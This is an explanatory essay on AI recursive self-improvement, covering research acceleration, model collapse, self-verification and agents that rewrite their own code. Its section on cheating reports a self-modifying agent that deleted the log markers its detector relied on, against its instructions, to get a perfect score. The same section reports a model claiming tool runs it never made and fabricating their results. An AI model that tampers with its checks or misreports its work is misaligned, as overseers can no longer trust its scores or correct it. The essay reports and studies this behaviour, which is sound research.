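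There are two good replies to this calculation. One is that AI has not sped up the growth of training compute, so the whole gain must come from software. If software accounted for half of the old progress, AI has made software progress about 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is nearly 5 per cent per point, which would make the loop only about three times too weak.

The other reply is that an average over nearly two years does not show what the latest models can do. If AI had made software progress only 1.2 times as fast until the last four of those 16 points, the return over those four would be about 15 per cent per point, which is just enough. An estimate like Naam's could therefore be right for the whole period but too low for the newest models. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how the gain was spread across the 16 points.

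The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, full RSI may be less than a year away. He quotes Todd, who had earlier doubted that a feedback loop was at work. Todd now extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

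That would partly answer Naam's objection, because AI's contribution would no longer depend on how fast people can direct and check it. But a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if the returns to research were below 1. Waiting for full automation before taking a possible acceleration seriously is also a mistake. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for this in May, pointing out that AI could speed up research substantially while people still did part of it.

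### What would settle it?

The most direct test would be to stop adding staff and chips and see whether progress kept speeding up. No company in a race will do this voluntarily, but one could run a similar test on a small scale. It could give comparable research teams the same number of chips, let some use the newest model and others the previous one, and measure how much each team improved algorithmic efficiency. Repeating this with every new model would show whether the gain per index point was rising or falling. Such trials are hard to run well. METR tried to measure how newer models affected programmers using randomised trials, but found that the method had become unreliable, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

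Less direct data would also help. Each quarter, a company could report how much its software had improved at a fixed level of training compute, along with the growth in its research staff and in the chips it used for experiments. If efficiency grew faster and faster while staff and chips grew at a steady or slowing rate, a one-off gain would be an unlikely explanation after two or three generations of models. The time between generations also matters, because a six-month loop gives only two results a year.

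Much of this data already exists. Anthropic gave METR records of headcount, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, along with internal forecasts for a future model, but the published report leaves out most of the details.

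## When does a system that learns from its own output get worse?

An AI can speed up research and still harm its successors if they learn from its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recall that von Neumann called it "degenerative" when machines build machines less complex than themselves. AI has two versions of this problem. One is model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. The other arises when a model misjudges which of its own outputs are good enough to learn from.

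### A shrinking bell curve

A bell curve is about the simplest model that can learn from its own output. Its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) describe it completely. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them. They then draw 100 imaginary heights from that curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat, without using the real heights again.

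Any sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the variance within a sample of 100 is on average 1 per cent too small. The expected variance falls by 1 per cent each round, and after 100 rounds it is about 37 per cent of the original.

Rare cases disappear first. Suppose the variance has fallen to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean hasn't moved. The share of heights more than one original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from the mean has dropped from 32 per cent to 10 per cent, and the share more than three original standard deviations away has dropped from 1 in 370 to less than 1 in a million.

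Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the original variance. After 100 rounds, a typical run has about 36 per cent of its original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

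Words can disappear in the same way. If a model only copies word frequencies, a word that happens to be missing from one generation's text has probability zero in the next, so it never comes back. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. A word that occurs ten times has an 82 per cent chance, and one that occurs a hundred times is almost certain to survive.

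More data slows the decline, because the time to collapse is roughly proportional to the number of samples. Using a similar model, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position* that people could train trillions of language models before noticing any collapse. So sampling error alone is hardly a threat to a model that learns from trillions of words.

### Language models trained on their own text

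Neural networks also make errors that more data does not remove. A network may be unable to represent the true pattern, or its training may not find the best fit. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested how all these errors add up in a real language model.

They started with OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from the collection and had it write the next 64. The resulting text, as large as the original collection, became the training data for the next generation. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

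Shumailov and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34, and they reported that training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, and performance got only slightly worse.

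The text deteriorated in two ways. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as expected from the bell curve. But they also produced passages that the first model would almost never have written. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The experiment showed that collapse can happen, but under harsh conditions. The model was tiny by present standards, and the main version used no real data after the first generation. The text-generation method also favoured the most probable continuations, which by itself removes rare material.

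Even a little synthetic data can do lasting harm, according to Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. With n training examples, of which a share p is synthetic, the error on real data is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data and c² measures how far the pattern in the synthetic data is from the real one. The first term shrinks as the amount of data grows, but the second doesn't, so more data eventually stops helping.

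This is true of any fixed share of flawed synthetic data. The paper's summary gives 1 per cent, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports 0.1 per cent for the same result, but these figures are examples, not thresholds. The harm at such shares is small. At 1 per cent, the second term is a ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² are equal, it exceeds the first term only when there are more than 10,000 examples for every input.

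Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 on simple children's stories. When they added synthetic stories, the models improved more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

### Adding to the old data

Developers keep the human text they already have when they finish a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short stories, using each model's output to train the next. Errors rose from one generation to the next when the output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to that data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories, so the data that prevented collapse didn't have to be human.

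Linear regression helps explain this. If each round's synthetic data replaces the old data, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the total in round i. Its random error is scaled by 1/i in the fit, so it adds 1/i² times the first model's squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's.

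Keeping the original data matters here, not just having more data. If each round's data set is larger but comes entirely from the latest model, the errors added in each round sum to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows slowly but without limit. In the experiments, models trained on growing sets of purely synthetic stories also got worse.

Adding new output to the old data does not prevent all losses. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a generator of human faces, errors still rose slowly, and glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that many studies find that adding to the old data keeps errors bounded, but few examine the long-term effects of different models learning from each other, which happens whenever developers collect text from the web.

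Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Gerstgrasser's, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's errors doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted this as collapse because the errors had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group counted it as evidence against collapse because the errors had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect catastrophic collapse in practice, but do expect models to lose some rare material.

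Recursive self-improvement sets a higher standard than any of these definitions. A series of models whose errors never exceed 1.64 times the original level has avoided runaway decline, but it hasn't improved. Improvement requires some way to select the better outputs.

### When checking is easier than solving

A model can learn from its own output if it, or something else, can recognise good answers more reliably than the model produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. The gap is large for factoring a number, because finding the factors may be very hard but multiplying them to check is quick. It may be small or absent for a research proposal, because judging whether an idea is promising can be as hard as coming up with it.

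Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of its problems, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of the right solutions and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 93 per cent of the accepted solutions are right, so the model can learn from much better data than it usually produces. If the checker instead accepts 80 per cent of the wrong solutions, only 64 per cent of the accepted ones are right, which is barely better than the 60 per cent the model would get without a checker.

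The survey by Chen and colleagues describes two systems from 2025 that use such filters, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In both, a model sets itself problems just within its reach and learns from solving them, with no tasks written by people. As with other synthetic data, this works best where a program can check the answers. Self-Verified Distillation (2026) uses no such program. The model answers unlabelled questions, judges its own solutions and trains on those it accepts. It still improved in mathematics, science and programming.

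Filtering has drawbacks too. Checking only the final answer lets through answers that are right by luck despite bad reasoning. A filter also removes every problem the model never solves, so the next round of training data may contain more of what it can already do. In some systems, the part that invents problems settles on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, and the part that solves them runs out of new things to learn.

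### A model that grades itself

A model can improve by its own judgement even if it knows nothing new. Suppose it answers each of 100 questions many times, then trains on its most common answer to each. On 70 of the questions, the most common answer is right and makes up 80 per cent of the attempts. On the other 30, the most common answer is wrong, and only 20 per cent of the attempts are right. The model's average score before training is therefore 62 per cent.

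If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its score rises to 70 per cent but can't go any further. The model now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time, and it no longer produces the occasional right answers that an outside check could have rewarded. A self-grading loop can thus improve a model at first while making its remaining errors permanent.

Rewards that depend on the model's confidence cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tan and others showing that these rewards are especially large for mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Training then reinforces the errors that the model is least likely to detect.

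Asking a model to review its answers does not necessarily improve them. In a 2024 paper, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse. For example, if a model has 80 of 100 answers right, and its review fixes 5 wrong answers but changes 8 right ones to wrong, its score drops to 77.

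That result is about the models of the time, and Huang's title says they cannot correct themselves "yet". Developers have since trained models to revise their work by rewarding correct final answers, so part of the outside feedback is now built into the model. A 2026 analysis in the survey also finds that unaided review can still help when the task has explicit rules to check, such as a word limit, but helps less with open-ended reasoning.

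Repeated review tends to run out of new ideas as well. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work ten times without outside information. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make it rise again. The experiment measured how much the text changed, not whether it got better.

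### Learning to please the grader

A separate grader avoids some of these shared errors, but a model can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Developers often use a second model as the grader, to imitate human ratings. According to a study cited in a survey by Chen and colleagues, such a grader agrees with people about 80 per cent of the time, but it tends to favour longer answers and its own answers. A model trained against it can therefore raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. As training continues, the grader's scores usually keep rising while true quality peaks and then falls, a pattern measured in another study in the survey.

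In ResearchArena, a test of AI systems that write research papers, an automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored the best system's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. The results were less impressive when reviewers also looked at the code and data behind the papers. A self-improvement loop that used only the first kind of review would train each new system to write convincing papers, whether or not the research was good.

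A-Evolve-Training, the system that spent four rounds improving a 30-billion-parameter model, had this problem and partly solved it. Its internal test scores reached record highs while its results on an outside test stayed the same. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat very high internal scores as evidence against a proposed change. This is a promising sign that AI can recognize a bad measure of progress, but the system needed the outside test for comparison.

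### Checks that don't depend on the model's opinion

An outside check can work without people, as long as its result doesn't depend on what the model thinks is right. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to study. All its training data was its own output, but the rules of chess determined who had won, whatever either player had expected. In self-play, the opponent also improves as the player does, so the games don't quickly become too easy.

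Tests do the same for programs, but less reliably. A program that passes every test can still have errors that the tests don't cover. If the model also writes the tests, they are less independent, because it can make the same mistake in the program and the tests. Agents that edit their own code depend heavily on tests.

Proof checkers are the most reliable of the three for open-ended work. They verify each step of a formal proof, so a model can generate millions of attempts with almost no risk of learning from an invalid one. But even when a proof is valid, the statement it proves can still be trivial or fail to mean what its author intended.

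A good check does not guarantee stable training either. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model learned programming from genuine test results. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The tests were still accurate, so the training process must have caused the collapse.

### Which loops keep improving?

Chen and colleagues rank feedback from most to least reliable: proof checkers, then tests and other results of running a program, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence. Self-improvement is generally stronger when the feedback is more reliable. They call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and it may partly reflect researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to check.

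Reliable feedback also needs a supply of suitable problems. A study of self-play in the survey found that training usually collapses if the selection of training data fails or if rewards don't match real success.

| Type of loop | Usual result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation learns only from the last one's unfiltered output | Gets worse | Strong: proofs for simple models, experiments with small networks |
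| Unfiltered output joins the original data | Errors stay bounded, but some variety may go | Good: a proof for linear regression, experiments with small networks |
| The model filters or revises its own output | Some gains, then a plateau or decline | Mixed: many experiments, with results that depend on the task |
| The model trains against a learned judge | Real gains at first, then only higher scores | Good for the pattern, but the turning point varies |
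| A reliable outside check selects the output, and problems stay varied | Improves | Strong for gains in programming and mathematics, weak for how long they last |

None of these loops can detect by itself whether it is still working on the right problem. A system could have accurate feedback, varied data and stable training, and still keep improving at a task that no longer matters. Chen and colleagues point out that detecting this requires criteria from outside the loop, and that researchers have no standard test for it.

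Nobody knows in general how much outside information a loop needs, but for the bell curve we can calculate the effect of a given amount. If 10 of the 100 heights in every round come from new real people, the expected variance settles at about 95 per cent of the original instead of falling to zero. With one real person per round, it settles at about 66 per cent. For AI systems, Chen and colleagues list the smallest amount of outside feedback that sustains improvement as an open problem.

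## How far have programs that rewrite their own code improved?

Programs that rewrite their own code have made large gains on programming tests, and the best now solve two or three times as many tasks as they did at the start. But almost all of them changed only the scaffold around a language model, while the model, the test and most of the search procedure stayed as people had set them. Some evidence suggests that these programs also get better at improving themselves, but none yet shows that their progress speeds up.

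### What the program changes

In their paper on self-reference, Zhang and colleagues distinguish four parts of itself that a language-model system can change. The table adds a fifth, the procedure that produces the changes.

| What changes | Example | Does it help with the next change? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and drafts | Self-Refine criticises and revises its own answers | Rarely |
| Memory and skills | SkillRL builds up a library of reusable skills | If the stored lessons are about making improvements |
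| Model weights | GENOME evolves small sets of add-on weights | If the new model also does the improving |
| Scaffold code | The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own tools | If the same code writes the next change |
| The procedure that produces changes | Hyperagents rewrite the part that does the rewriting | Yes, if the new procedure is better |

Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer lasts only until the task ends, whereas changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

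The last row determines whether self-improvement is strong in Yampolskiy's sense, which requires a system to get better at improving itself. If a fixed program makes a hundred changes to a chess program, the chess program may play far better, but the fixed program gets no better at improving it. Allowing a system to edit its improver isn't enough either, because the edits might do nothing or make the improver worse.

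*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) names the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) and the Gödel Agent as the first experiments with agents that modify their own scaffolds. In STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2024, a program uses a language model to write solutions to various problems, and the system then revises that program according to how good its solutions are. The Gödel Agent edits its own code while the code is running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), and can also edit the procedure that makes the edits, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. The newer systems test their changes instead of requiring a proof.

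A weakness of both early systems is that getting better at a task may not help an agent make the next improvement. An agent that gets better at arithmetic puzzles, for example, hasn't necessarily become any better at rewriting Python code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by making programming the task. (This is a different group from the one that wrote about self-reference.) Their system, the DGM, started with one simple agent made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The agent could edit all of its own code but not the model's weights.

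In each round, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The DGM then tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't score higher than its parent.

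After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in Python software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot test, which consists mostly of other tasks, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, so nearly a third of the apparent gain did not carry over.

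The improvements were fairly ordinary. For example, the agent learned to replace specific text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent that the test's organisers had checked.

The researchers also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed:

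| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The newest agent is always the parent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursion. The DGM gained 30 points on SWE-bench when the improved agents wrote the changes, compared with 19 when the starting agent wrote every change. The share of new agents that could still edit code was also higher, at about half compared with about a third. This suggests that the later agents had become better at modifying themselves.

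The SWE-bench comparison seems to rest on a single run of each version, since one run of the full DGM takes about two weeks. On Polyglot, three runs of the DGM averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference there.

With the fixed improver, most of the gains came early, while the full DGM kept finding better agents for longer. At rounds 4 and 56, the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent produced agents that scored worse than their parents. If the DGM had kept only agents that improved on their parents, that line would have ended.

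Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting scaffold solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that test only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Gains also transferred unevenly between the tests. The best SWE-bench agent doubled the starting score on Polyglot, while the best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

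### Which ancestor to build on

The DGM chooses which agents to build on partly by their own scores, but an agent with a mediocre score can have excellent descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore estimates an agent's promise by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 and 9, while agent B solves 9 and its two children solve 13 and 14. A's family has solved 29 of 60 tasks and B's has solved 36, so the HGM is more likely to build on B, even though A itself scored higher.

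Wang and colleagues checked how well this estimate predicts the best score among an agent's descendants, leaving out results that would have given the answer away. They compared it with the measures used by the DGM and by SICA, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as a coding agent that edits its own full codebase, with no separate agent to do the improving. On SWE-bench the correlation was 0.78 for the HGM's estimate, 0.29 for the DGM's measure and 0.44 for SICA's. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. If every estimate counts equally, the HGM's correlation falls to 0.51, only slightly better than SICA's.

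In a direct comparison, all three systems started with the same agent, which solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After at most 800 trials, each testing one agent on one task, the HGM's best agent solved 34, the DGM's 32 and SICA's 30. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the HGM needs less computation is more convincing, because it used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231.

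A larger run used all 500 tasks, 8,000 trials and a better starting agent. The score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On tasks from a related test that the agent had not seen, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent, a gain about two-thirds as large. A leading human-designed agent using the same language model scored 39.6 per cent on those unseen tasks.

The large run used ten times as many trials as the small one but gained half as many percentage points. The same percentage-point gain means different things at different levels, but the odds of solving a task show a similar pattern. They roughly doubled in the small run and rose by about 40 per cent in the large one. One would expect this if improvements get harder to find, especially as the researchers had already improved the starting agent for the large run. But two runs on different sets of tasks aren't enough to measure how quickly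 the returns fall.

Better evidence about failures can also help. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the HGM's search but changed what an agent sees before it edits itself. The agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another lineage, instead of studying one failed attempt. With a fairly small Qwen model and only 24 self-modifications, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. The HGM reached 77.9 per cent with the same number of trials and modifications. The gain also held on the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks.

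On SWE-bench the improvement was much smaller, from 41 to 47 of 60 tasks, compared with 44 for the HGM. Liu and colleagues then took the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder. From a starting score of 16.7 per cent, the Mendel agent rose to 26.7 per cent, but the HGM agent fell to 13.3 per cent. The drop may be noise, but the HGM agent's 27-point gain on Polyglot did not carry over to the harder test. The researchers could do only a few repeated runs, so it is also unclear how much of the Mendel system's lead was luck.

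### Do they get better at improving themselves?

The DGM's agents can become better at writing changes, but a fixed procedure written by people still generates their instructions on what to change. Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the DGM, removed this restriction in her next system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It combined a part that does the task and a part that makes improvements in one program, which could edit both. The improver's initial instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

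The researchers ran this system for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting which research papers conferences had accepted, and designing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. On new papers, its accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in a format that the test could not read, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right format. When the researchers kept the improver fixed, the typical run remained at 0. An agent that other researchers had designed by hand scored 63 per cent.

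The next experiment is the most direct test of compounding so far. The researchers froze improvers from these runs and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better program for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original improver typically produced no gain, while the ones from these runs raised accuracy by 63 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver, since transferring it alone gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the part that did the old tasks.

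The experienced improvers had added code to track scores over time and to store notes on which changes had worked and why. Both additions are useful for almost any task, which may explain why they transferred so well. The transfer is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs, although here, too, the starting score was zero because of the answer format.

A better improver didn't clearly lead to a better final result. When the researchers let both kinds of hyperagent keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task, the experienced ones reached 64 per cent and the original ones 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 64 per cent is hardly more than the 63 per cent that the frozen improvers had achieved in 50 rounds. The experienced agents reached that level sooner, but the gains then mostly stopped. A run that began with a grader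 designed by people improved it from 67 to 70 per cent, so 64 per cent wasn't an absolute ceiling. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

A fuller test would freeze the improver at several points, perhaps after 0, 50, 100 and 150 rounds, and give each version the same starting program, language model and number of attempts. If the four versions raised the program's score by 0, 20, 25 and 26 points, the improver would still be getting better, but by less each time. Even steadily rising gains wouldn't guarantee that the original loop speeds up, because each round of that loop starts from a better program, which is harder to improve.

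The rule for choosing which agent to modify also stayed fixed in the main *Hyperagents* experiments. Another system, Dream-RSI, instead improves its strategy for exploring possible solutions and leaves the coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

### When the evaluator changes too

A fixed test limits how much any of these systems can improve, because an agent may reach the maximum score or learn to exploit the test's flaws. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators improve along with the agents. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

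The search proceeds in stages. During each stage, one fixed AI evaluator grades the agents' work while the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on cases with known answers, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, the best evaluator takes over, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old one because the two evaluators' scores are not comparable.

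For programming, the new evaluators work alongside ordinary tests. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. At the model's low reasoning setting, a simple scaffold solved 68.8 per cent of the tasks kept back for the final test. A search with a fixed evaluator raised this to 75.0 per cent, and the Red Queen system raised it to 82.1 per cent. During the search, the two systems at first did about equally well for the same amount of computation. The fixed-evaluator search then found no better programmer for the rest of its run, while the Red Queen system kept improving.

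The scaffold helped less when the model reasoned for longer. Its advantage over the simple scaffold was 13 points at the low reasoning setting, 9 at medium and less than 3 at high. Much of what the system had discovered apparently helped the model reach, with less reasoning, results it could also reach by reasoning for longer.

The evaluators in the Red Queen system change, but the cases with known answers, the language model and the program that runs the search stay fixed. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" for self-improvement that also changes its own criteria and has no fixed external standard. By that definition, even this system is bounded, at least as long as it uses the known cases to choose between evaluators.

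### Higher scores without better work

The clearest case of cheating comes from a side experiment with the DGM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had used a tool it hadn't run, and even made up the result. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code add special markers to its logs whenever it actually ran a tool. If the markers showed up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The DGM then had 150 rounds to reduce the problem.

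One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had been instructed not to change the markers in the logs, but it removed them, so the detector no longer found anything. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. Selecting agents by score alone would have favored the one that cheated. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

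A higher score may not reflect better work, even when nobody has tampered with the test. In the Red Queen experiments, the share of AI-written papers that a panel of four AI reviewers accepted rose from 22 to 40 per cent. But one reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the best AI writer's papers, while another accepted 86 per cent. No human reviewed the papers, so it is unclear how much they improved.

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was also too lenient, accepting AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80 per cent of real conference decisions. But equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the AI papers are about as good as the human ones, which nobody had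 checked.

Mathematical proofs gave another mixed result. The Red Queen system's best prover had a slightly higher average mark than a system designed by people, 4.33 against 4.07 out of 7, but this lead disappeared when the researchers left out the grader that their own system had evolved. The prover also earned full marks less often, on 48 per cent of the proofs against 55 per cent, so its higher average would be no improvement for a mathematician who needs a complete proof. The differences in average mark and in full marks are both small enough that they could be due to chance.

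### Improving the training process

All the scaffold systems above use language models that somebody else trained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future DGM could rewrite its own training code and produce a new model, but they left this out because of the cost.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms, has already cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The DGM's rise from 20 to 50 per cent looks much larger, but the DGM began with a deliberately simple scaffold, whereas Google's engineers already had strong reasons to make Gemini's training efficient. Even so, it would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time.

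The feedback is also much slower than in the DGM, where a new agent can write the next change as soon as it has passed its tests. Faster training improves AlphaEvolve only if Google uses the saving to train a better Gemini and then runs AlphaEvolve on it. That takes months, and people make the decisions along the way.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much smaller loop that anyone with a suitable chip can run. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model has become better at predicting text. Each experiment can build on the code from earlier ones, but the agent stays the same because the small model is far too weak to replace it. METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which the agents' progress levelled off, used a very similar loop.

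## Must a self-improving system contain a description of itself?

A self-contained program needs a description of itself to direct changes to every part of itself. But a system can improve for a very long time without that ability, as evolution did. The question goes back to the late 1940s, when von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine at least as complicated as itself.

### Von Neumann's puzzle

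In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for a book published in 1966, von Neumann pointed out two obvious facts that seem to contradict each other. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to follow that description, so it should be the more complicated of the two. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from much simpler ones.

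By "complication" he meant roughly how much a thing can do, rather than how intricate it looks. He concluded that machines with fewer than a certain number of parts can make only simpler machines, while those above that threshold can make machines at least as complicated as themselves. The process can then become "explosive", with each generation building a more capable one. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but had no good estimate, and he warned that these ideas would stay vague until someone defined complication properly.

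The main obstacle is that a machine can't simply contain its own plan. In a later version of the theory, von Neumann's machines are patterns on a grid of square cells, and a plan lists the state of every cell. In his notation, the plan of a machine with N cells takes up at least 2N + 12 cells, so a machine of 10,000 cells would need a plan of more than 20,000 cells, which can't fit inside it.

He therefore put the plan on a tape attached to the machine, and gave the machine three parts:

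- a constructor, which builds whatever machine a tape describes
- a copier, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two, attaches the copied tape to the new machine and releases it.

If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds a second machine with its own tape, which can repeat the process. The machine uses the tape twice, as instructions for the constructor and as data for the copier. Because of the copier, the tape doesn't have to describe itself, which would require a description of that description, and so on forever. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained that the process isn't circular because the three parts exist before anyone writes their description, and attaching the tape doesn't change them.

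The tape can also describe an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually makes the offspring sterile, but one to the description of the extra device passes to every later generation, as a mutation does. Von Neumann required that a machine be able to pass on such changes because even a growing crystal copies itself in some sense. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argue that he was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution, not just self-copying. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he saw both evolution and self-copying as ways to get complex automata that could solve real problems.

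His construction shows that a machine can build its equal. He was more cautious about whether machines would go on to build better ones, because he thought that question first needed a clearer definition of "efficiency".

### A program that prints itself

The same structure fits into one line of Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

This is a quine. The part before the second semicolon stores a piece of text under the name `s`. The rest, `print(s % s)`, treats that text as a template, fills in its blank and prints the result. In a template, `%r` marks a blank that Python fills with a value in quotation marks, and `%%` stands for an ordinary per cent sign. The program runs as follows:

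1. The template is `s = %r; print(s %% s)`.
2. Python puts the text of `s`, in quotation marks, where `%r` was. This gives `s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s %% s)`.
3. Python turns the last `%%` into `%`. It leaves the text it has just inserted alone, so the `%r` and `%%` inside the quotation marks survive.
4. The program prints `s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`, which is its own code.

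The stored text plays the same role as von Neumann's tape. It serves once as the template and once as the data that fills the blank.

A program that can rebuild its own code can do more than print it. Changing `print(s %% s)` to `print(len(s %% s))` and `print(s % s)` to `print(len(s % s))` makes the program print 51, the number of characters in its own code. It could also search its code for errors or output a changed version.

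### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick always works. Let φₑ be the function that a program e computes, and let f be any computable procedure that turns every program into some program. In the form usual today, Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e for which

φₑ = φ_f(e)

In words, however a computable procedure transforms programs, at least one program behaves the same before and after the transformation.

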